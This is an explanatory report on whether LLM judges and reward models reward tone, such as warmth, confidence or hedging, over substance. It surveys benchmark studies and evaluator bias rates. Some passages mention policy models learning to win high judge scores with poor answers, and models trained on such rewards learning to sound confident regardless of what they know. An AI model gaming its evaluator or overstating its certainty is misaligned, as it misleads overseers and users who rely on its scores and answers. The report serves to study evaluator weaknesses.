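# Do LLM Judges and Reward Models Mistake Tone for Endorsement?

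## What do automated evaluators score, and what would count as mistaking tone for endorsement?

Companies that build AI systems need to know how good the systems' answers are, but there are far more answers than people can read, so other AI models now do much of the evaluation. Some of these models are LLM judges, which are large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) prompted to score a text, label it, or choose the better of two. Others are reward models, which developers train on recorded preferences to give any response a single number. This report calls both "evaluators".

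An evaluator has only the text to judge, and that text has a tone as well as content. If two answers make the same claim, one warmly and one curtly, and the warm one scores higher for its warmth, the evaluator has responded to tone. An evaluator can also mistakenly report approval if it takes admiring words at face value when the writer is using them to criticise.

### How an LLM judge reaches a score

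To build an LLM judge, a developer gives a general-purpose language model an instruction and the text to evaluate, then reads the judgment from its reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of this practice. In its single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a numerical score. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks one or declares a tie. If a correct solution exists, the developer can include it in the prompt for reference. The judge can also assign labels, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", if the instruction asks for a category.

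The method spread because human raters are slow and expensive, and because it seemed to work. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. By June 2026, *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, by Usami, Hara and colleagues, was calling LLM judges a practical default for comparing open-ended answers.

The instructions given to LLM judges are often short. A prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then requests one whole number from 0 to 100. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a longer prompt, the one for MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions by Zheng and colleagues. That prompt instructs the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants,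 but it doesn't mention tone.

A judge's score can also be finer-grained than its scale suggests. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, so a judge that replies "7" may have come close to replying "8". In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) train models on scores from 0 to 9, which they compute by averaging the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. A judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gives a score of 7.4. A friendlier opening line that shifts a little probability from 7 to 8 would therefore raise the score, even if 7 remained the judge's most likely reply.

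### How a reward model learns its number

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model too, but add a part that outputs a number instead of words. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a typical case, starts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and adds a linear predictor on top of the last layer, which reduces the model's internal representation of a text to one score. The paper treats that score as a proxy for quality.

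The training material is preference data: pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or a model has marked the better one. To get from marks to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If response A has reward rA and response B has reward rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.5, the gap is 0.5, and the model predicts that a rater would choose A about 62% of the time, since 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores wouldn't change it, and a reward of 2.0 can't be interpreted by itself.

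During training, the software computes the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice in each pair, and assigns a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.47 when the probability is 62% and about 0.13 when it is 88%. The software then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) on reward differences.

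A preference label records which response a rater chose, but not why. If one rater picks an answer because it is accurate and another picks it because it is warm, their labels are identical. For example, if raters chose the warmer of two equally accurate answers 62% of the time, and accuracy and warmth simply add up, the best-fitting scores would include a bonus of about 0.5 for warmth. That bonus would apply to every warm answer, so one that scored 0.3 lower on accuracy would still come out about 0.2 ahead.

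A trained reward model scores each response separately, as *JudgeBench* (2024) points out, and the response with the higher score wins. A pairwise LLM judge reads both responses together and can follow written criteria. A finding about one kind of evaluator therefore may not hold for the other, and it isn't always easy to tell which kind a paper is about. Liu and colleagues, for instance, use "LLM-judge" for both.

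### Tone, sentiment, stance and endorsement

Tone is how a text sounds, apart from what it claims. Sentiment is a narrower term from automated text analysis, and *Stance Detection* (2023) defines it as positive or negative emotional valence. Stance is the author's position on a stated target, which can be for, against or neither. For example, "What a lovely morning" has positive sentiment but no stance on the death penalty.

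Someone who calls a budget cut "harsh but necessary" sounds negative but supports the cut. *Stance Detection* gives an example of the reverse, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is joyful but opposes Trump. A text can also express a stance on a target it doesn't mention. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) quotes a tweet that calls Jeb Bush "the only sane candidate" in the Republican line-up. The tweet praises Bush, and a reader can infer that its author opposes Donald Trump.

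Mohammad and colleagues also measured how well sentiment predicts stance. They had people label more than 4,000 tweets for both, on five targets such as atheism and the legalisation of abortion. They then scored a hypothetical system that has perfect sentiment labels and assigns positive tweets to one side and negative tweets to the other, using whichever assignment works best for each target. This system scored 53.1 out of 100, compared with 40.1 for always guessing the most common stance. On abortion, the scores were nearly equal, at 41.3 and 40.3. Even the system's scores may overstate how well sentiment predicts stance, because the researchers counted sarcasm and mockery as negative language, so their labels already include some judgement of what the writer meant.

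Tone is still a clue to endorsement, which is partly why it can mislead. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) covers 87,617 messages from sixteen partisan channels. Both camps used the same vocabulary to write about death and victims, but the pro-Israel channels mostly used a neutral, report-like register, while the pro-Palestine channels were markedly more negative. A classifier that learned to guess the camp from the register would often be right, but it would misclassify grieving pro-Israel messages and neutral pro-Palestine reports.

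Endorsement is a stance in favour that the author actually holds. Approving words don't establish it, and a stance label may not either. Mohammad and colleagues told their annotators to label a tweet "supports" even if it only repeated someone else's favourable view, in a quotation or a news story, and left the tweeter's own view unknown. A classifier could match those labels perfectly and still be a poor measure of what people endorse.

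Quotation involves the distinction between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas"; "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives these examples and traces the philosophical discussion back to Alfred Tarski and W. V. Quine. The paper studies counterspeech, meaning posts that answer hateful or false claims. Someone who writes that a vaccine is an experimental gene therapy uses the phrase and asserts the claim. Someone who replies that the claim about "an experimental gene therapy" is inaccurate only mentions it. Across 1,826 such pairs, replies repeated an average of 3.44 consecutive words from the statement they answered, and people writing online often leave out the quotation marks. The offending words therefore appear in both texts, even though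 only the first asserts the claim.

### Two errors that are easy to run together

Suppose a draft report claims that a new bus lane has cut traffic across a whole city, but its only evidence is a count of cars on one street on one Sunday. Three colleagues comment on the draft.

| Comment | Tone | Stance toward the draft |
|---|---|---|
| "Excellent work. The traffic count really settles it." | admiring | for |
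| "One street on one Sunday can't support a claim about the whole city." | plain | against |
| "Excellent work. One street, one Sunday, and the whole city explained." | admiring | against |

The last comment is ironic criticism, which uses positive words to convey a negative judgement. If an LLM judge has to label whether each colleague supports the draft, and it chooses "supports" for this one, it has mistaken tone for endorsement in the strict sense. This is a stance error, because the judge has reported approval that the colleague doesn't hold.

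A tone effect, by contrast, is a change in score caused by tone alone, and it doesn't require irony. With a friendly opening, the plain comment becomes "Thanks for sharing this, I enjoyed reading it. One street on one Sunday can't support a claim about the whole city, though." The two versions are a matched pair, with the same substance but different tones. If an evaluator scores how accurate each comment is about the evidence and gives the plain version 7 and the friendly one 8, the extra point is a tone effect. This can happen even when the evaluator correctly labels both colleagues as critics of the draft.

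The two errors can shift a score in opposite directions. Suppose the task is to rate how well each comment judges the draft. An evaluator that gives a bonus for admiring words will score the ironic comment too high, while one that takes the irony for sincere praise will score it too low, because praise for such a weak draft is bad feedback. An evaluator with both faults might give the right score by accident, so a score alone can't show that the evaluator understood the comment.

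This distinction matters most for reward models, which output a number and don't state what an author believes. Researchers can measure a tone effect directly by scoring a matched pair of texts that differ only in tone. They can only infer a stance error, from a pattern of scores that misreading the author's stance would explain better than a simple bonus for warm words.

### When tone belongs in the score

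Evaluators are often right to consider tone. A condolence letter that gets every name and date right but sounds impersonal is a bad letter, and when a user asks for gentle comments on a first poem, gentleness is part of the task. But a cheerful introduction doesn't make the statement that water boils at 100°C at sea level any more correct, so an evaluator scoring correctness shouldn't rate it higher for its tone.

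Usami and colleagues test judges with pairs of texts that are equal in quality but differ in surface form. They show each pair in both orders and count how often the judge picks the same text both times. For most of their measures, they can say whether a higher or lower score is worse. They decline to do so for this one because sensitivity to style may be useful if style is part of what the judge is supposed to measure.

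A tone effect is an error only relative to a stated purpose. Warmth should not affect a rating of accuracy, but it can reasonably have some effect on a rating of helpfulness, since people may take in a correction more easily when it is kind. This standard is harder to apply to reward models, because their only criterion is the preferences of the people who compared the responses. If those people preferred warmth, a model that rewards it has predicted their preferences correctly, and any error is in using that prediction to measure something else.

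Hedges, phrases such as "I think" or "possibly" that mark uncertainty, are the hardest case because they affect both tone and substance. A writer who says "I think the bridge opened in 1932" vouches less firmly for the date than one who says "The bridge opened in 1932". If the writer really is unsure, the hedge is informative, and an evaluator that marks it down penalises honesty. Adding a friendly greeting is much less likely to change the substance than adding "I think".

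### Where the scores go

The harm from each error depends on how people use the score, and it is mildest for benchmarks. Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used chatbot benchmark, has GPT-4.1 as its default judge. If that judge favored a friendly tone, a friendly model would rank higher without giving better answers, and somebody might then choose the wrong model.

Mistaking tone for endorsement is more serious when the scores are used for training. For tasks where no program can check the output, such as creative writing, Liu and colleagues describe feedback from a reward model or LLM judge as the main way to train. The model produces many answers, and training reinforces those that score well. A small bonus for warmth hardly matters in a single comparison, but over many answers it can make the model steadily warmer. Liu and colleagues saw the general problem in their own experiments, where models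 learned to earn high scores from a judge with answers that weren't good.

Safety testers use the scores as evidence of whether a model behaves badly. In Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model puts the tested model in simulated situations, and a judge model rates the transcripts for traits such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it too. Anthropic also bases public claims on automated results of this sort. In July 2026, it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit.

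In such a test, a stance error could make a model that quotes a dangerous idea to reject it look like one that favours it. Judges also have to track who wrote what. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), two judges, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rated parts of audit transcripts from 1 to 10 under instructions to score only what the auditor had written and ignore the tested model's behaviour. The researchers averaged the two ratings. Averaging helps when judges err in different ways, but it doesn't remove a shared bias toward a particular tone.

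In content moderation, mistakes about stance affect ordinary users. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, June 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The company planned to have AI handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees have since told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance and take down legitimate posts. Meta says that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content. Both could be true, because accuracy can improve on average while getting worse for posts whose wording doesn't match their stance.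 For example, a system may remove a post that repeats a slur to condemn it but leave up one that expresses contempt in polite words.

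## Do evaluators prefer confident answers to hedged ones?

In most experiments, evaluators prefer confident answers to hedged ones, but they usually favor plain answers, which express neither confidence nor doubt, over both. To test this, researchers add a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I'm certain that" to an answer and see whether the evaluator's verdict changes. Some evaluators rarely change their verdicts, while others reverse almost half of them.

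### Hedging an answer that the judge can check

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark of 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and New Bing to factual questions. Each answer comes in three versions: plain, confident and hedged. GPT-4o inserted the confident and hedging phrases from a list of those language models use most often, and people then fixed the awkward results. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and one version, and marks that version correct or incorrect.

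This judge doesn't need to consider hedges. If the reference answer is "Watson and Crick", then "I'm not certain, but it was Watson and Crick" is correct. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
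| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Llama-3-8B, a small open model, rejected more than half of the correct answers when they were hedged. The larger Llama-3 model was barely affected, but GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, accepted 19 points fewer. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones. Llama-3-8B rejected hedged answers whether they were right or wrong, so better judgement doesn't explain why it caught 87% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were hedged, up from 47%.

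In the other part of EMBER, the judge chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer in each of 823 pairs, without a reference. When only the correct answer was hedged, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93% to 88%, GPT-4-turbo's from 93% to 86%, and Llama-3-8B's from 77% to 47%, which is worse than guessing. Llama-3-70B, which hedges had barely affected when it had a reference, fell from 89% to 72%. Judges seem to rely more on wording when they have to judge correctness without a reference.

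Hedging can reverse a judge's ranking of two models. When Llama-3-70B compared answers by GPT-4o with answers by the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, it preferred GPT-4o 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, that figure fell to 22.8%. A model that hedged only when it was unsure would be penalized less, but it would still be penalized for being honest about its uncertainty.

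Nine human annotators did better. They judged a sample of EMBER's answers against the reference and were right 87.3% of the time on plain and confident versions and 87.0% on hedged ones.

### Reward models and the people who train them

A reward model normally scores replies without a reference answer to check them against. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project score replies to questions about capital cities that began in plain, confident or hedged ways. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies would mean that a rater picks the plain one more than 99% of the time.

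The preference data behind that reward model showed a much smaller difference. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and in direct comparisons raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The researchers conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty. That may be right, but the texts also differed in other ways, and some of the hedged ones may have been worse. The test replies were also fragments, such as "I think it's", so the large gap in scores may not carry over to complete answers.

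In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each complete answer, identical except for an appended line stating the writer's confidence as either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and compared their scores. They tested ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model whose training method lets it also serve as a reward model. Both consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher score, even when raters had originally rejected the answer.

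Human raters can make the same mistake when checking takes effort. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told five language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Crowdworkers found errors in 2.2% of the authoritative answers, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The models wrote new text for each tone, so the true number of errors changed too, but crowdworkers missed far more of them in the authoritative answers.

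Ratings of assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run either way, since higher quality may also make an answer seem more assertive. EMBER's annotators probably weren't swayed by the wording because they had the correct answer, whereas these crowdworkers had to look facts up.

### JudgeBiasBench: both kinds of evaluator on the same pairs

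*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which tests eleven LLM judges and seven reward models for twelve biases. Seven of the biases concern the surface of an answer: its length, citations, formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone and concrete detail. The others concern a hint that the second answer is a considered revision of the first, a claim that most people prefer one answer, the order of the answers, and mentions of the writer's gender or race.

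The answer pairs come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people marked the better of two answers. For the assertiveness test, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers in each pair to make the worse one more confident and the better one less confident, changing as little else as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the new pairs, and the researchers kept only those where it still agreed with the human preference. This left 351 pairs for assertiveness, 295 for sycophancy and 397 for emotional tone. Two PhD students checked 100 rewritten pairs across the seven surface biases and found that the better answer was still better in 97.

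The benchmark's main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

rate = (pairs judged correctly before the rewrite but wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before the rewrite)

If a judge gets 300 pairs right and then gets 30 of them wrong after the rewrite, its rate is 10%. The rate excludes pairs the judge got wrong before the rewrite, so it doesn't count errors due to lack of knowledge. The table gives the rates, in percent, for a selection of evaluators.

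| Evaluator | Type | Assertiveness | Sycophancy | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general LLM judge | 5.9 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2 | general LLM judge | 9.0 | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general LLM judge | 11.6 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | general LLM judge | 35.3 | 39.7 | 22.3 |
| Selene-1-Mini | specialised LLM judge | 43.8 | 30.0 | 20.6 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | specialised LLM judge | 68.4 | 45.4 | 51.4 |
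| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 6.3 | 13.7 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | reward model | 20.7 | 19.8 | 8.6 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | reward model | 28.1 | 16.6 | 12.4 |

Specialised judges, which are models trained specifically to evaluate, did worst, with assertiveness rates from 26% to 68%. General models ranged from 6% to 35% and reward models from 6% to 28%, so neither type is clearly safer. The two best reward models come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and the researchers credit their results to larger and cleaner preference data. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to bias. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and the Skywork model in the table were both right on about 83% of the original pairs, but their rates across all biases were 23.3% and 11.4%, respectively. The newest evaluators in the study date from 2025, so today's leading models may do better.

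The rate also includes some noise, because an inconsistent judge will reverse a few verdicts after any rewording. The number of reversals from wrong to right helps show how much. Across all the biases, GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times, so it clearly favored the altered answers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291. For the Skywork model, they were 288 and 243, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.056). Much of the apparent bias in the best evaluators may therefore be inconsistency.

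Zhou, Huang and colleagues also trained evaluators to resist these cues. They kept the preferred answer to each question and had GPT-4o write extra bad ones, which combined subtle errors with a tempting feature such as confidence. An LLM judge first studied examples of good reasoning about such cases, then practised on more of them by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct choice. The reward models learned to score the good answer above all the bad ones at once, by minimising this penalty:

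−log[ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the score of the good answer, s₋ is the score of the original bad answer, each sᵢ is the score of an extra bad answer, and τ is a constant, which the researchers set to 0.5. With a single bad answer and τ = 1, the formula gives the Bradley–Terry penalty.

The overall rate of an LLM judge built on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, but only to 20.7% with the same training minus the extra answers. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B scored 12.2%, compared with 33.3% after ordinary training, and one built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.3%, compared with 31.2%. Results on general tests of judging mostly held up, apart from a loss of about three to four points on JudgeBench.

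The training may overcorrect, however. The new Qwen reward model was right on 80.5% of the altered pairs but only 75.5% of the originals. In both the training data and the benchmark, the added confidence always came with a bad answer, so an evaluator could score well by treating confidence as a sign of error. Alternatively, the filtering may have left pairs that were easier after the rewrite. A test that also put confident wording on the better answers would help distinguish these explanations.

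### A hedged right answer against a confident wrong one

One of EMBER's questions asks for the first prime number above 50. The answer is 53, because 51 is 3 × 17 and 52 is even. Suppose an evaluator must choose between "I'm not sure, but I think it's 53" and "It's definitely 51". These answers differ in both content and tone, so a single choice can't show which difference mattered. Adding a confident 53 and a hedged 51 gives a pair of answers for each number that differ only in tone.

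| | Hedged | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "I'm not sure, but I think it's 53." | "It's definitely 53." |
| Wrong | "I'm not sure, but I think it's 51." | "It's definitely 51." |

If the task is to score correctness, both answers of 53 should get full marks and both answers of 51 should get none. An LLM judge given the reference answer only has to compare two numbers, yet Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o rejected many correct hedged answers. A judge without the reference has to determine that 51 isn't prime. In EMBER's pairs of a hedged correct answer and a confident wrong one, GPT-4o chose the correct answer 90% of the time and Llama-3-8B 52%.

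A reward model's preference depends on how many points content and tone each add to the score. In the OpenAssistant model, confident openings scored 2.68 points more than hedged ones. Suppose that being right adds 2 points and that the two effects are additive. Then the wrong answer, "It's definitely 51", scores 0.68 points more than the correct but hedged 53, and the model predicts that a rater would choose it 66% of the time. If confidence added only 1 point, the hedged 53 would score higher.

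An evaluator used to train an honest assistant should give some weight to certainty. It should rank the confident 53 highest and the confident 51 lowest, with the hedged answers in between. Leng and colleagues trained a reward model in this way, teaching it to score high stated confidence above low for answers that raters had preferred, and the reverse for rejected answers. They then used it to train Llama3-8B. On a set of school maths problems, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 6.44 points smaller than after standard training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. An evaluator has a tone effect if it gives both numbers the same bonus for "definitely" instead of rewarding confidence only when the answer is right.

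### Is confidence evidence that an answer is right?

An evaluator without the reference answer could reasonably treat confidence as evidence of correctness, since people who know an answer may tend to state it firmly. This depends on whether the writer is calibrated, meaning that the writer sounds less sure when an error is more likely. The argument doesn't justify a preference for confident answers in a judge that has the reference answer.

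In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) compared how often hedged and unhedged answers were wrong in five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that lacked a key detail, and didn't ask the models to express uncertainty. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the odds of error were about 2.6 times as high for hedged answers. An evaluator with no other information would be right to lean toward the unhedged answer.

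But it would learn little, because 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Using the wording to choose between a random right answer and a random wrong one would be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss (an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). The models also did not reliably hedge when they were guessing. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

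The choice of hedge is even less informative. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, calculated how often seven models, including GPT-4o, were right when they used a given phrase, such as "fairly certain". These figures were off by an average of 8 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset, and by 18 on other datasets.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared the phrases that 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used to express confidence with the models' internal confidence instead of their accuracy. They estimated internal confidence by asking each question repeatedly and checking whether the answers contradicted one another. Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency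 came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. An evaluator therefore has little reason to treat "possibly" and "I think" very differently.

A mild preference for unhedged answers is therefore defensible when an evaluator can't check the facts, but some measured preferences are stronger. Hedges cut GPT-4o's win rate from 58.6% to 22.8%, so its odds of winning fell almost fivefold, compared with the factor of 2.6 found by Sadi and colleagues. The comparison is rough, since the models and questions differ and a win isn't the same as a correct answer.

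If confident answers score higher, a model trained on those scores can learn to sound confident regardless of what it knows, which makes its tone weaker evidence of its knowledge. *Relying on the Unreliable* found signs of this in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, where the base model produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version trained on human preferences did the opposite.

### How readers respond to confident wording

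In the same study, 25 people played a trivia game with an AI agent. They saw a difficult question and the first words of the agent's reply, then chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. They relied on it almost 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and equally often when it was plain. When the agent hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. People evidently read plain statements as confident, so the plain answers that evaluators prefer aren't neutral for readers.

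In another version of the game, other participants saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen correctly. When Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy, they chose correctly 97% of the time. When Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, they chose correctly in only 76% of those rounds and 86% of later ones, even though Marvin's wording matched its accuracy from then on.

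The risk extends beyond English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly confident answers were wrong across five languages, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but this didn't protect readers, because bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English.

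Hedges help readers only if they are on the right claims, and an evaluator that penalizes every hedge can't encourage that. In an experiment from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people working with an AI model accepted 59% of its wrong contributions. When the researchers hedged all the wrong contributions and no others, acceptance of them fell to 34%, with no significant change for the correct ones. When the researchers instead placed hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, only 69% of the hedges fell on errors. These hedges lowered acceptance of the errors they marked from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance, and acceptance of the correct contributions they marked from 87% to 49%.

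## Do evaluators prefer warm, flattering or cheerful answers?

Evaluators' preferences depend on the kind of warmth. LLM judges pick flattering answers much more often than people do, but they mark down cheerful answers to maths and science questions. Friendly answers tend to win in preference data, though friendliness may not be the reason. There is less evidence on reward models, and it is more mixed. None of the experiments below required an evaluator to identify what an author supports, so they measure the effects of tone, not errors in judging the author's stance.

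### Cheerful answers to maths and science questions

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye et al., 2024) introduced CALM, which tests LLM judges for twelve biases. CALM's sentiment test uses 150 maths and science questions. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct and complete answers, one clear and one muddled. It then rewrote each answer in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones. The judge compares one emotional answer with one plain answer. If tone makes no difference, the judge should keep choosing the clear answer.

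Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran nine of CALM's tests in October 2026. They tested seven LLM judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026, and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. Typed decision models are much cheaper to run than LLM judges and, unlike a typical reward model, read both answers together.

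The table shows how often each judge chose the clear answer, in percent, with the four tones combined.

| Judge | No emotional tone | Clear answer emotional | Muddled answer emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 | 71 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 38 | 99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 18 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 42 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 38 | 99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 27 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 30 | 99 |
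| Typed decision models (median) | 99 | 42 | 100 |

The clear answer lost most of its wins when it had an emotional tone. That tone didn't help the muddled answer, except slightly with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer judges were no better than GPT-4o, although they had almost stopped favoring answers because of their position.

When the clear answer was cheerful, the median 2026 LLM judge changed its verdict in 44% of cases, compared with 75% when it was sad, 76% when it was fearful and 80% when it was angry. Making the muddled answer cheerful changed only 2% of verdicts. A strong preference for cheerfulness would have changed more, but a weak one could have gone undetected because the judges already favored the clear answer so strongly.

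It is less certain that the judges were penalizing tone itself. The two answers differ mainly in clarity, and an emotional rewrite can easily make a clear answer less clear. One angry version begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" before giving the price of two cars. That opening adds clutter as well as anger, and a reader might prefer the muddled answer for either reason. Lukassen and colleagues found that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. Differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation among LLM judges. The study had no human verdicts on the same pairs that could have shown whether the judges were overreacting.

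The test also covers only questions with definite answers, where many readers would find an exclamation mark out of place. The same judges might favor cheerfulness in a birthday message.

The results of any benchmark of this kind depend on whether the better or the worse answer has the emotional tone. If judges dislike a tone, adding it to the worse answer makes them look unbiased or even more accurate. JudgeBiasBench adds its cues to the worse answer, which may be partly why emotional tone hardly affected its best evaluators.

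### A reward model that favors positive wording

By contrast, the reward model in *SEAL*, by Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), tended to favor positive sentiment. The model came from the OpenAssistant project, and its training data included 160,800 pairs of conversations that Anthropic had collected to teach models to be helpful and harmless. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label every text for 19 features, then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward when the others stayed the same. Positive sentiment had one of the largest effects, along with harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence.

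To test this further, Revel and colleagues had a small language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, changing the style but keeping the meaning. The reward model agreed with the human preference on 74% of pairs before the rewrite and 71% after. They then checked whether changes in the labels for helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence, eloquence and sentiment went along with new errors. Only sentiment had a statistically significant effect.

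The odds of a new error were 1.13 times as high when the human-preferred answer became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected answer became more positive. (In the second case, the paper's wording is "chosen", but its notation refers to the rejected answer.) Both results are consistent with evaluators slightly favoring positive wording. If a pair had a 10% chance of producing a new error, odds 1.13 times as high would raise that chance to about 11.2%.

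This doesn't necessarily conflict with the CALM results. The reward model is small and several years older than most of the judges in the rerun, and it scores each answer separately. Its data are also conversations, where a positive reply is often better. The researchers didn't control which texts became more positive, so other changes Mistral made at the same time could explain part of the effect.

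### Friendliness, politeness and enthusiasm

A reward model could learn such a bonus from its training data if the preferred answers are usually the friendlier ones. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that they are in *JudgeProfile*. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets, in which people, AI models or a benchmark had marked the better answer. They asked 21 LLM judges which answer in each pair had more of each of 87 attributes, such as friendliness, detail and correctness. The judges made each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the researchers kept only the judgments that stayed the same.

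The next table shows how often the answer with more of an attribute was also marked as better. Each figure is the median across the 21 judges' readings, and 50% means no association.

| Attribute | Agreement with the dataset's label |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 78.8% |
| Warmth | 66.1% |
| Friendliness | 64.3% |
| Detail | 63.5% |
| Politeness | 63.3% |
| Enthusiasm | 63.0% |
| Sycophancy | 51.8% |

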